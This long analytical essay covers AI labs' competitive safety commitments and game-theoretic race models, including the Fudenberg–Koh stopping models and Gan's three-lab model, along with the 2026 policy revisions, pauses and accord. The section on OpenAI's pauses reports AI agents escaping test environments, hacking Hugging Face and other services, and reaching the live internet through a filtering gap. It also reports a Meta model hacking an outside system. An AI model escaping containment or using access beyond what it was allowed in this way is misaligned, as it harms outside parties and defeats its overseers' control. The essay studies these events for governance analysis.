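Each team would still be tempted to break it. A team that secretly cut its safety level to 0.7 would raise its chance of winning from 50% to about 60%, and its expected payoff from 0.40 to about 0.42. Because this gain is small, a modest fine would remove the temptation, but only if the regulator could detect the cut before the race ended.

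## What laboratories did to their safety commitments under competition

Since 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic have tied parts of their safety policies to what their rivals do. In February 2026 Anthropic withdrew a promise, partly because its competitors might not do the same. Race models predict this kind of behaviour. But later in 2026 both companies stopped some of their training on safety grounds, and OpenAI did so while Anthropic was still saying it had no need to.

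### Clauses about rivals

A laboratory's safety policy lists dangerous capabilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and the safeguards a model needs once it has those capabilities. Laboratories write these policies themselves and can change them.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two levels of dangerous capability. A model with "High" capability needs safeguards before release. A model with "Critical" capability, such as one that can break into many well-protected computer systems without human help, also needs them during development. OpenAI promises to "halt further development" of such a model until the company has specified those safeguards.

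OpenAI may relax its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous system without adequate ones. It must first confirm that this has happened and judge that relaxing its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer. OpenAI's announcement of the framework summarized this as "we may adjust our requirements". Critics, including Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, objected to that line, according to Fortune (2025).

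Under OpenAI's framework, its internal safety group also considers the risk that other companies' models already pose when it judges whether the safeguards for a release are sufficient. OpenAI does not have to announce how much this affected the decision.

A footnote in the May 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy contains a similar clause. Anthropic wrote that if a competitor reached a dangerous capability without equivalent protection, "we might decide to lower the Required Safeguards", because its own models would then add little to the total risk. In that case, Anthropic would acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate.

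OpenAI's clause cannot start a race to the bottom, because OpenAI must keep its safeguards stronger than those of the rival it is responding to, but it can spread a rival's cut in safeguards. Suppose a careful laboratory's AI has a 20% chance of causing a disaster if it wins, and a careless rival's has a 70% chance. If the careful laboratory relaxes its safeguards until its own risk is 65%, and then wins half the time, the overall risk is 67.5%. Keeping its safeguards would make the overall risk lower as long as it still won more than 5% of the time.

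A smaller cut to safety is easier to justify. If accepting a 40% risk raised the careful laboratory's chance of winning from 10% to 35%, the overall risk would fall from 65% to about 60%.

### Anthropic's 2026 revision

Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026. It had previously committed to keeping the risk from its models acceptably low whatever its competitors did, although the 2025 footnote already allowed an exception. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic writes of these recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

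Anthropic's stated reason is a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others carried on with weak protections, the careless developers would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this has not happened yet. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead".

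Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model in two situations:

- It is clearly ahead of everyone else. It will then delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer has a significant lead.
- Every competitor with such a model can already make that argument. Anthropic will then delay until its own safeguards are at least as good.

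Neither promise covers a close race in which one competitor is careless, even though the pressure to cut safety should be greatest there. In April 2026 Anthropic added that it would "strongly consider pausing" in other cases too. The changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* describes that month's changes as mostly clarifications.

Competition was only one of the reasons Anthropic (2026) gave. The company also said that it often could not tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, which makes it hard to argue that the risk is low but does not prove that it is high. Laboratory trials with real users could help, but more powerful models are available by the time the trials finish. Anthropic had also hoped that governments would act as the dangers became clearer, but they had moved slowly. Some of the later safeguards might be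 impossible for one company to implement alone. The research organisation RAND considers its highest security standard "currently not possible" and expects that meeting it would require help from national security agencies.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic abandoned many earlier commitments, including one not to go ahead when that would be dangerous. Anthropic now promises to make good arguments for safety, but Mowshowitz points out that the company itself decides which arguments are good. Holden Karnofsky, who advocated the change, thinks the earlier strategy of making specific commitments was a mistake and prefers ambitious public goals.

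GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* takes a position between the two. It argues that honesty about constraints is better than promises a company will not keep, but warns that other laboratories may use the revision as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. It describes Anthropic's new requirement to publish regular risk reports as an improvement, but notes that these still rely largely on what the company says about itself.

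### How much effort goes into safety

Changes in a laboratory's safety policy do not show how much safety work it does. The race models concern how much less safety work a laboratory does than it would without rivals, which nobody can observe. A safety budget can also grow while its share of total spending falls. If a laboratory spends 10% of its budget on safety, then doubles that amount while tripling everything else, the share falls to about 7%.

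The available figures cover only parts of the effort:

- **Staff.** In its May 2025 policy, Anthropic expected its security standard to require roughly 5–10% of employees to work on security and related tasks. This was a forecast, and much of that work also protects trade secrets. After the incidents of summer 2026, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability, according to 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), but reliability is also something customers pay for.
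- **Computing.** OpenAI promised in July 2023 to devote a fifth of the computing capacity it had then secured to the control of very advanced AI, over four years. It dissolved the responsible team in May 2024. In August 2026 it estimated that monitoring its models adds roughly 20% to the computing used by the activity being monitored. If that activity took a quarter of all its computing, monitoring would cost 5% of the total.
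- **Testing time.** The Decoder mentions reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. Faster reviews could mean less care, but OpenAI was also automating its tests and releasing models more often. Six one-month reviews take as long as one six-month review.
- **Outside grades.** In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark heads, gave Anthropic a C+, OpenAI a C and Google DeepMind a C−. Such grades depend heavily on what companies disclose, and the institute campaigns for stricter regulation.

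Together these figures are too patchy to show whether safety's share of the effort has risen or fallen. In November 2026 OpenAI began letting four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, assess its safeguards from inside the company (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*). Their assessments could eventually produce better evidence.

### OpenAI's two pauses

In July 2026 some of OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services. On 7 August OpenAI concluded that an upcoming model, Astra, might have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity.

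OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models the company intended to release. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for good results. The largest planned run remained on hold after the two weeks, while smaller runs and evaluations continued. TechSpot reports that OpenAI also delayed Astra's release.

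The new safeguards were insufficient, Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*. On 20 September an agent meant to search a stored copy of the web found a gap in the filtering and reached a public chatbot on the live internet. OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the run. It then suspended all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026).

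The second pause ended on 1 October, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. The company announced on 23 October that it had resumed training (Reuters, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026). Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a training job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

#### What the pauses cost

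OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays" to its research but gave no amount. It abandoned the training run that had reached the internet and planned to start a new one, so it lost at least some of the computing time already used. ChatGPT and OpenAI's other public services stayed available to customers, which limited the loss of revenue.

The first pause lasted two weeks. The second lasted 11 days counting from the incident on 20 September, or six days counting from 25 September, when OpenAI announced it. Together the pauses lasted 20 to 25 days, about a quarter of the 93 days by which the best open-weight model trailed the closed models in December, so a delay of this length is commercially significant. But the length of the pauses is a poor measure of how far OpenAI fell behind, because some work continued during the first pause and the largest run was on hold for longer.

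#### What rivals did

Days before OpenAI announced its first pause, Anthropic insisted that its safeguards were strong enough for it to continue (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). By 2 September Anthropic had paused some training too, a decision Fortune (2026) connects with an incident during a cybersecurity test by the UK's AI Security Institute. So Anthropic paused after a problem with its own model, and not simply because OpenAI had paused.

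*OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), from Rep. Lieu's office, describes a similar problem at Meta, where a model in development hacked an outside system after a testing company set up the test incorrectly.

No government was going to make the other laboratories wait. During the second pause, President Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*).

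#### Why OpenAI stopped anyway

In the simplest race models, a laboratory's carelessness does harm only if that laboratory wins. But the incidents of 2026 happened before release, and outsiders could trace the damage to a particular company, so a careless laboratory may face lawsuits, new regulation and nervous investors whether or not it wins. OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to list on the stock market, and Fortune observed that they seemed to be competing over which took safety more seriously.

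Their pauses are therefore good evidence that a laboratory will accept delay after a visible failure. They are much weaker evidence of how it will treat risks that have not yet harmed anyone, where stopping sets it back just as much but earns it less credit.

### Rivalry, new evidence or unworkable rules

A company can weaken a commitment because keeping it would help rivals, because new evidence suggests the danger is smaller than it thought, or because nobody can apply the rule as written. Companies have given all three reasons, and new evidence has also led to stricter rules.

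| Change | Reason the company gave | Type of reason |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024: up to six months between full tests, instead of three | Frequent testing left too little time for thorough testing | Unworkable rule |
| OpenAI, April 2025: no longer tracks persuasion as a severe risk | It does not fit the definition of severe harm | Different view of the risk |
| Anthropic, May 2025: security standard no longer covers sophisticated insiders | Few employees could steal a model, and they add little to this risk | Different view of the risk |
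| Anthropic, February 2026: separates its own plans from its advice to the industry | Rivals may not follow, thresholds are unclear and some safeguards need collective action | Rivalry and unworkable rules |
| Anthropic, July 2026: redefines its threshold for automated AI research | The threshold was hard to put into practice | Unworkable rule |
| OpenAI, September 2026: wants written safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues | Training had entered a new era of risk | New evidence, leading to a stricter rule |

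The last row comes from OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which sets out early guidelines and not yet a finished rule.

Companies choose which reasons to publish for changing their safety commitments, and the reasons overlap. A three-month testing schedule may be unworkable only because the laboratory is hurrying to release its next model. Anthropic narrowed its security standard in the same month it first put the standard into force, which could reflect a better understanding of the threat or pressure to meet a deadline.

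A company's response to changes in its rivals' behaviour would be more informative. If it changed a commitment because of competition, it should restore the commitment once competitors accept the same limits, and support a law that imposes the old rule on everyone. If the rule was unworkable, a law would not help because regulators could not apply it either, and the company should instead propose a clearer rule that is equally strict. If the company was responding to new evidence, it should be able to publish that evidence, and should tighten its safeguards when evidence shows greater risk, as OpenAI did after its models escaped.

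By these tests, Anthropic's February revision had at least two causes. Anthropic wants all frontier developers to meet the stricter standard, which is consistent with rivalry being one cause. Another was uncertainty about whether its models had crossed the biology threshold, which a law would not have resolved.

A laboratory could weaken its commitments without changing its written policy. If crossing a threshold forces it to stop, its managers have a reason to treat an ambiguous test result as a pass. Legal duties may limit this. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is separate from its voluntary policy and covers legal requirements, such as those of the EU's AI Act, that also apply to its competitors.

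Anthropic's promise to delay when it is clearly ahead could directly test whether competition keeps it from delaying. With no close rival, competition would be a poor excuse for continuing without a strong safety argument. But Anthropic would judge for itself whether its lead was large enough for the promise to apply.

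## Fudenberg and Koh: when to stop if going on may end everyone's profits

At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, the heads of two AI laboratories said they would like AI to develop more slowly. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said that a slightly slower pace might be good but would take coordination. Asked on another panel whether he would support a pause if every company and country joined in, he answered "I think so", according to Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world’s too busy to help*. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he wished Hassabis's longer timelines were right, but that Anthropic could not simply slow down because geopolitical adversaries were building the same technology and an agreement with them would be very hard to enforce. According to the World Economic Forum's transcript, he added that if America stopped selling chips to China, the only competition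 left would be between him and Hassabis, and they could work that out.

Transformer also reports Amodei saying that a slower pace would be better for the world. The Forum's transcript and Digital Watch's *The Day After AGI* (2026) both attribute that remark to Hassabis, but the two men clearly agreed on the point.

Transformer calls the firms' position a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side gains by continuing, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both stopped. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) argue in *Racing to Ruin* that this is true only while the danger is fairly low. Above a certain level, each firm wants to stop if the other does, so they face a coordination problem.

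To illustrate the difference, suppose two laboratories' future profits are worth 100 each if both stop now. If only one goes on, its profits are worth 130 and its rival's 60. If both go on, their profits are again worth 100 each. Going on may also cause a disaster that destroys both laboratories' profits, and the chance is the same whether one or both go on.

| Chance of disaster | If the rival stops: value of stopping, of going on | If the rival goes on: value of stopping, of going on |
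|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100, 117 | 54, 90 |
| 40% | 100, 78 | 36, 60 |

At 10%, each laboratory does better by going on whatever its rival does, so both go on and end up with 90 instead of 100. At 40%, a laboratory should do whatever it expects its rival to do, because stopping alone gives up profit without removing the danger. Above about 23%, stopping becomes the better response to a rival that stops. Hassabis and Amodei's statements fit the 40% row, though an executive gives up nothing by favouring a pause that nobody expects.

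### The stopping condition

Drew Fudenberg of MIT and Andrew Koh of Columbia model two firms that advance their technology at the same steady speed until each stops for good. A firm's profit rises with its own level and falls with its rival's. The higher of the two levels, the frontier, sets the hazard rate of a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits. Only developing the technology, not using it, creates this risk, so once both firms have stopped, the risk disappears and they keep earning from what they have built.

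Unlike the laboratories in the one-shot safety models, a firm here can watch its rival and respond.

Take a firm that earns 10 a year, which is worth 100 at a discount rate of 10%. A small further advance would raise its profit by 1%, adding 1 to that value, but it carries a 2% chance of losing everything, at an expected cost of 2. The firm should stop. In general, a firm whose rival has stopped should stop too as soon as

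growth in its profit per unit of progress ≤ hazard rate.

The discount rate drops out because it changes the gain and the loss in the same proportion.

A firm's profit growth depends on where its rival is, which gives the frontier an upper and a lower limit. To find the upper limit, or ceiling, Fudenberg and Koh imagine a firm that is level with its rival and always wrongly believes the rival is about to stop. The firm expects to pull ahead, though its rival will in fact keep up, so it overestimates the gain from going on. The ceiling is the level at which even this firm would stop.

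Neither firm goes past the ceiling if each can see the other. If one stops there, the other has no reason to continue and stops immediately. Each firm therefore knows that it can end the race by stopping.

The lower limit is the level at which a firm would stop if its rival had never advanced, leaving the firm in effect a monopolist. Fudenberg and Koh assume that a rival's advances never reduce the value of a firm's further progress relative to its current profit. The firm that stops last therefore has at least as much reason to continue as the monopolist would.

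### A contest for shares

In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, each firm earns a share of a prize. The prize grows with the firm's own technology at a rate β, and a firm at level x with a rival at level y gets the share

e^(γx)/(e^(γx) + e^(γy)).

This is a contest success function in which γ measures how much relative position matters. When the firms are level, a firm's profit rises with its own progress at the rate β + γ/2. The hazard rate starts at 0.2 and grows exponentially at a rate of 0.4.

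With β = 0.3 and γ = 1, profit grows at a rate of 0.8 while the firms are at the same level. The hazard rate reaches 0.8, four times its starting value, at a level of ln(4)/0.4, or about 3.5. That level is the ceiling, and the floor is about 1.9. If relative position did not matter (γ = 0), profit would grow at a rate of 0.3, and the ceiling and floor would both be about 1.0.

Two firms that could sign a binding agreement to stop together would choose 1.0 as well, because when they advance side by side neither gains any share and only the growth of 0.3 is left. The hazard rates give the chance that disaster strikes before the frontier reaches each level:

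| Where the frontier stops | Level | Chance of disaster on the way |
|---|---|---|
| Binding agreement, or γ = 0 | 1.0 | 22% |
| Floor | 1.9 | 44% |
| Ceiling | 3.5 | 78% |

At a discount rate of 10%, stopping together at the ceiling is worth about 31% less to each firm than stopping together at 1.0. But 1.0 is below the floor, so the firms cannot stop there without a binding agreement. If they watch each other closely, they eventually stop racing, but much later than both would like.

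If a firm stopped at a level of 2, hoping its rival would follow, the rival would go on to about 2.8 and take 69% of the prize. In the equilibrium that Fudenberg and Koh calculate, the firm expected to stop first therefore waits until the ceiling, and both stop there together. When relative position matters more, with γ above about 1.8, the firms stop at different levels, both below the ceiling.

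Competition can leave firms worse off even when the two limits are close together. In another example, better technology lowers a firm's production costs and the hazard rate is constant at 0.5. The floor is 0.51 and the ceiling is 0.59, but firms that could agree on a common stopping point would not advance at all, because much of what one firm gains from lower costs is profit the other loses.

### When a stop takes time to notice

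Now suppose a firm learns only after a delay that its rival has stopped. During the delay, the firm that stopped first makes no progress while its rival keeps advancing, and the danger continues. Each firm would therefore rather stop second, so the race past the ceiling becomes a war of attrition.

This war of attrition is over which firm stops first rather than which runs out of money. Holding out raises the chance of disaster for both firms, whereas for BSB and Sky it cost cash every week. The firm that stops first stays in the market and keeps selling what it has built. It loses only the advantage its rival gains before noticing that it has stopped.

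Fudenberg and Koh consider a case where a firm's own progress raises its profit at a rate of 0.5 and its rival's progress lowers it at 0.25. The hazard rate is 1 and the discount rate is 0.1. Read as annual rates, they imply a 63% chance of disaster within a year if either firm continues. If news of a stop takes a month on average, stopping second instead of first is worth about 5% of a firm's value, while each month that both hold out costs each firm about 6%. Neither therefore has much reason to wait. Fudenberg and Koh prove more generally that when detection is fast, the expected overshoot past the ceiling shrinks roughly in proportion to the detection delay.

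With slow enough detection, never stopping is an equilibrium, because a firm that stopped would probably be wiped out before its rival noticed. Other equilibria, in which both firms stop, still exist. In this case the critical average delay is

(hazard − own gain + loss to rival)/(discount rate × own gain) = 0.75/0.05 = 15 years.

A lower hazard rate shortens the critical delay, but it stays at five years or more as long as both firms would still want to stop together. Frontier laboratories release new models every few months, so if one stopped advancing, a rival would surely notice within a year or two. If both were known to be willing to stop, the delay in noticing would be unlikely to keep them racing on its own.

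### Doubt about whether the rival would ever stop

Amodei's objection was about trust, not the speed of news. Fudenberg and Koh add this concern to their model by supposing that each firm may be a type that never stops, whatever happens.

Two rational firms can then either stop one after the other, with the first hoping the second will follow when it finds out, or stop together on a date that each expects the other to keep. Stopping together usually takes less trust when news is slow, because neither firm has to wait for the other to notice that it has stopped.

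With low trust, nobody ever stops and disaster is certain. With medium trust, rational firms may stop together at once, but racing for ever is also an equilibrium. With high trust, stopping first pays if the other firm seems likely to keep holding out, and rational firms will probably stop. For the rates used above, Fudenberg and Koh's formulas put the boundaries at the following chances that the rival is willing to stop:

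| Average time to notice a stop | Nobody stops below | Stopping first can pay above |
|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 6.9% | 30.1% |
| 2 years | 8.7% | 17.4% |
| 1 year | 11.1% | 11.1% |
| 6 months | 7.9% | 7.9% |
| 1 month | 5.2% | 5.2% |

The medium zone lies between the two figures, and it vanishes once news takes about 13 months or less.

Suppose two firms each put the chance at 8.3%. If news takes four years to arrive, they can stop on an agreed date. If the delay is cut to two years, neither firm stops, and a further cut changes this only if it brings the delay below about seven months.

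The reason is that a firm loses less by waiting to check on its rival when news arrives faster. If the rival never stops, a firm that kept the agreed date loses about 0.44 years' worth of current profit. If the rival does keep the date, a firm that waited has run an extra risk of disaster, which costs it about 5.9 years' profit when news takes four years and 4.5 when it takes two. The rival has an 8.3% chance of keeping the date, so when news takes four years, the expected loss is 0.49 years' profit from waiting and 0.40 from trusting the rival. When news takes two years, the expected loss from waiting falls to 0.38, so both firms wait and neither ever sees the other stop.

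In the ordinary war of attrition, a weaker firm may quit at once if there is a small chance that its rival will never quit. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, similar uncertainty can keep both firms going, because a firm that stops would still suffer from a disaster the other caused.

The levels of trust in the table are very low because the hazard is high. In this example, racing forever is worth barely more than one year's profit, while both firms stopping is worth ten years' profit. If the hazard rate were 0.6 instead of 1, the boundary with a one-month delay would rise from 5% to 14%. Firms therefore need more trust to stop a moderately dangerous race than a very dangerous one. They also need to agree on how dangerous the race is, which may be harder.

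### Pausing until safety catches up

A permanent stop is more than most people in the industry want. Fortune (2026) reported that in July 2026, employees of several frontier companies signed a statement asking the US government to support international work on the tools needed to "pace" AI development. They did not ask any company to slow down yet. In September, Amodei argued for slowing development so that safety research could catch up, and Hassabis, Sam Altman and Elon Musk soon expressed support.

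In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when profit-seeking firms could do this without a government. Each firm can now choose any speed from zero to full speed, and can pause and resume. Safety research advances steadily at a fraction g of full speed. The hazard rate is zero while the frontier is at or below the level safety research has reached. Above that level, it is positive and may rise with the distance. A pause does not end the danger immediately, because models already ahead of safety research remain dangerous until the research catches up.

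Fudenberg and Koh compare racing, in which both firms always go at full speed, with pacing, in which firms that are level with each other and with safety research advance only as fast as that research does. If one firm falls behind, it goes at full speed to catch up while the leader decides whether to wait.

Write α for the rate at which a firm's own progress at full speed raises its profit, and β for the rate at which its rival's progress lowers it. The outcome depends on the effective hazard, which is the constant hazard rate that would make racing exactly as costly as the actual risk does:

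- Below (1 − g)(α − β), only racing is an equilibrium.
- From there up to (1 − g)α, both racing and pacing are equilibria.
- Above (1 − g)α, only pacing is.

These results cover strategies that depend only on the current levels of the two firms and of safety research.

Suppose α is 50% a year and β is 35%, so profits grow by 15% a year when both firms race. Suppose also that safety research advances at half of full speed and the discount rate is 20%. The two cutoffs are then 7.5% and 25%. The table gives values in years of current profit, for firms that start level with safety research.

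| Hazard rate while ahead of safety | Both pace | Both race | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8 | 10 | Racing only |
| 15% | 8 | 5 | Racing and pacing |
| 30% | 8 | 2.9 | Pacing only |

At a 5% hazard rate, the firms have no coordination problem, since both prefer to race. Only people outside the firms, who would also suffer in a disaster, could object. If the firms cared about that wider harm, they would pace at lower hazard rates.

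At 15%, both firms prefer pacing, but neither can bring it about by slowing down alone. One way to sustain pacing is for both to threaten to race forever once either firm stops pacing. This threat is credible because racing is the best reply to a rival that races. At 30%, racing is no longer the best reply, so the threat is not credible. A firm that is ahead would gain by staying level with safety research for a while, even if its rival never slowed, because the leader's own progress creates the danger.

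Faster safety research favours pacing, because a firm that matches the speed of the research gives up less growth. Raising g from 0.5 to 0.8 in the example lowers the cutoffs to 3% and 10%, so only pacing would remain at a hazard rate of 15%. But when the hazard rises with distance from safety, racing is sometimes still possible even if safety research advances almost as fast as the firms can.

Firms that start too far ahead of safety research will not wait for it to catch up. At a hazard rate of 15%, two equally advanced firms in the example would pause together for up to two and a half years. If safety research needed longer than that, they would earn more by continuing to race. A plan to pace frontier development may therefore fail if it comes late, even if it would have worked earlier.

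Fudenberg and Koh show that if firms can make their behaviour depend on the whole history of the race, they can sometimes both earn more by taking turns at risky development than by pacing. This cooperation could leave everyone else less safe than pacing would.

### Hidden internal models

Laboratories usually have better models in-house than the ones they sell. Fudenberg and Koh suppose that a new model stays hidden for a fixed time and affects profits and risk only when the firm deploys it. A firm that secretly races during that time builds up a lead before its rival can react. If the rival then starts racing too, it cannot close the gap, because both firms are now moving at full speed.

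With a hidden period of one year and g at 0.5, a firm that deviated from pacing would keep a lead worth half a year of full-speed progress for as long as both firms survived. In the example, pacing holds only if models stay hidden for less than about three months when the hazard rate is 8%. The limit rises to a little over a year at 10% and about three and a half years at 15%. Pacing can hold however long models stay hidden if the hazard rate is above the upper cutoff, but it can never hold if the rate is below the lower one.

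A few months of secrecy therefore matter most when the danger is only just great enough to make pacing worthwhile. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could gain by committing to reveal their internal progress, for instance by having an outside evaluator such as METR work inside the company. OpenAI has already let such evaluators in, but to support pacing, the evaluators would also have to tell rivals how capable the unreleased models are.

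Faster disclosure only helps in this model, whereas it can hurt in *Racing to Ruin*, because here neither firm doubts that the other is rational. Disclosure would work less well here too if the firms suspected each other of being set on racing whatever happens.

### How well the assumptions fit AI

#### Two firms

The AI race has ten large contestants, but the argument for the ceiling extends from two firms to any number that can observe each other perfectly. Each firm that stops leads another to stop, until only one remains and it prefers to stop too. Trusting rivals to stop is harder when there are more of them. If each rival independently has a 90% chance of being willing to stop, the chance that all of them are willing is 90% with one rival and 39% with nine.

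In *Racing to Ruin*, a laboratory behind the frontier adds no danger until it passes the level at which the leaders stopped. The best open-weight model is about three months behind the closed ones, so the leaders could perhaps stop for that long before that model's developer caught up, or longer if catching up depends on copying them. If models behind the frontier are dangerous too, Fudenberg and Koh expect that a firm that stops will lower the risk for those still racing, which may encourage them to continue for longer.

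#### A known hazard

Both firms in the model know the hazard rate and agree on it. AI researchers, however, disagree widely about the danger, and the more optimistic laboratory may determine how far the frontier advances. Suppose that in the contest for shares, one firm would stop at 3.5 because it correctly believes the hazard rate starts at 0.2, while its rival believes the rate starts at 0.05. The rival would go on to about 5.4, raising the chance of disaster from 78% to 98%. Better evidence about the danger might therefore do more to stop such a race than better monitoring of rivals.

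#### Danger that ends when development ends

The ceiling in *Racing to Ruin* also depends on the danger disappearing once both firms stop. Fudenberg and Koh briefly consider a hazard that remains at its highest level for ever. A firm then has to bear the existing risk whether it stops or not, so it compares growth in profit only with the extra risk that further progress would add. It stops when that growth is no more than

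(rise in the hazard rate per unit of progress)/(discount rate + hazard rate).

In the contest for shares, the hazard rate grows at 0.4, so this fraction can never exceed 0.4. Profit grows at 0.8 as long as the firms are level, so they never want to stop. A higher but constant danger gives them even less reason to stop, because a firm that expects to be wiped out soon has little left to lose. AI may fall between the two cases, since copies of a dangerous model could keep causing harm after training stops, but better safeguards could reduce the harm over time.

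#### No cost of development

Neither paper includes the cost of development, which is a large omission for AI. Such costs should make firms stop sooner. If each unit of progress cost a fifth of a firm's value in the contest for shares, the ceiling would fall from 3.5 to about 2.7 and the chance of disaster from 78% to 63%. Money a firm has already committed, for instance in computing contracts it cannot cancel, does not make it stop sooner.

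The firms in both papers also earn a profit throughout, and they stop to protect it. Alphabet is profitable and Anthropic is close to it, but OpenAI is still losing money heavily. If revenue from its current models cannot cover its costs, stopping would leave it with losses instead of a steady income, so it might choose to continue despite the danger, for a chance of future profits.

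## The White House Accord and a calibrated race between three laboratories

On 29 September 2026, during OpenAI's second training pause, President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised to check and audit their safety controls, but they accepted no limit on how fast they develop AI. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) uses a model of three competing laboratories to argue that such an accord can reduce the danger somewhat but will not slow the race.

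### What the companies signed

Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chip maker Nvidia. Five of the ten laboratories that were training models on a large scale in the summer of 2026 thus signed, but the four Chinese laboratories and Mistral did not.

The two-page accord sets out four layers of controls and audits, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). The accord gave no deadlines, but the companies agreed on some in December.

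| Layer | What each company promises | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, and make sure they do not hack other systems | Plan by 31 December 2026, minimum standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems | 31 December 2026 |
| External auditor | Have an independent body assess whether the controls work | Hire by 31 December 2026 |
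| Board committee | Have independent directors receive the reports and oversee the fixes | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 |

The companies will also meet regularly to set safety standards. The accord contains no penalties and creates no legal duties, though it includes the statement that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" (webindia123, *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence*, 2026). Trump told reporters that the companies would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*, 2026).

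A government task force called the Super Intelligence Force oversees the accord. It started work in October by telling laboratories to report incidents and warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). On 3 December it met the six companies and agreed the deadlines in the table. The promises are still voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

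Amodei and Musk had both supported slower development earlier in September, but the accord they signed does not mention speed.

### How the model works

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models what he calls the takeoff period, which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each of three laboratories chooses a fixed share of its computing capacity to use for capability research throughout the period. Safety research takes 5% of capacity, and the rest serves customers.

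A laboratory that uses half its capacity for capability research finishes in 18 months. With a research share x, it takes T months, where

2^(T/12) = 1 + 1.83 × √(0.5/x).

Halving the share to 25% delays the finish only to 22 months. Capacity doubles every six months whatever the laboratories do, so a slower laboratory has more capacity for the later stages.

A laboratory's chance of winning the prize depends on when it finishes compared with its rivals. Each month of lead over a rival multiplies its odds against that rival by about 1.08. A laboratory that finishes a year before two rivals who finish together wins 55% of the time, compared with a third of the time when all three finish together. Suppose each laboratory's business is worth 50 even if it loses, and the prize adds 150 for the winner. If all three finish together and there is no catastrophe, each can expect 100 on average.

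A catastrophe at any laboratory, by which Gan means a loss of control over AI, wipes out the value of all three. The danger rises with the AI's capability and with the speed of progress, and falls as the laboratories learn from safety research. A year of safety research cuts the danger at every later level of capability by almost two-thirds, so a slower laboratory is better prepared when it reaches the dangerous levels.

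Gan leaves out revenue from customers during the takeoff period, so capability research has no financial cost for a laboratory, and only the danger discourages it. Losers in an all-pay auction lose the money they bid, but here a higher bid also raises the risk for everyone. The model therefore covers how laboratories use their computing capacity, not how much of it they buy.

### What a month's delay has to achieve

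Suppose the three laboratories are tied and one of them considers finishing a month later. Waiting a month for its profits costs it 0.25% of their value, since Gan assumes a discount rate of 3% a year. Its chance of winning also falls by about 1.67 percentage points. With a prize of 150, this reduces the 100 it expects by 2.5, or 2.5%. The delay costs 2.75% in total.

In return, everyone is more likely to survive. Let M be the percentage by which the chance of survival would rise if all three laboratories took an extra month. If M were 8%, for example, a 25% chance of survival would become 27%. A laboratory that delays alone raises the chance by only M/3, because the other two go on as before. It accepts the delay only if M/3 is at least 2.75%, so M must be at least 8.25%.

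For N laboratories, the condition is

M ≥ N × r + κ × (N − 1) × q.

Here r is the monthly discount rate, κ is the strength of the contest (0.075 per month), and q is the prize's share of the industry's total value (150 out of 300, or one half). The 8.25%, which Gan rounds to 8.3%, has three parts:

- 0.25% for time preference
- 0.5% because two-thirds of the harm from a laboratory's haste falls on the others
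- 7.5% for the contest

If a common rule sets the same research share for all three laboratories, a delay does not change any laboratory's chance of winning, and the three together receive the whole benefit of the added safety. They accept another month of delay whenever M is at least 0.25%.

### Racing compared with a common rule

| | Research share | Takeoff period, months | Chance of catastrophe |
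|---|---|---|---|
| Four or five laboratories racing | 95% | 15 | 81% |
| Three laboratories racing | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Two laboratories racing | 11% | 28 | 53% |
| Common rule, with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 | 47% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |

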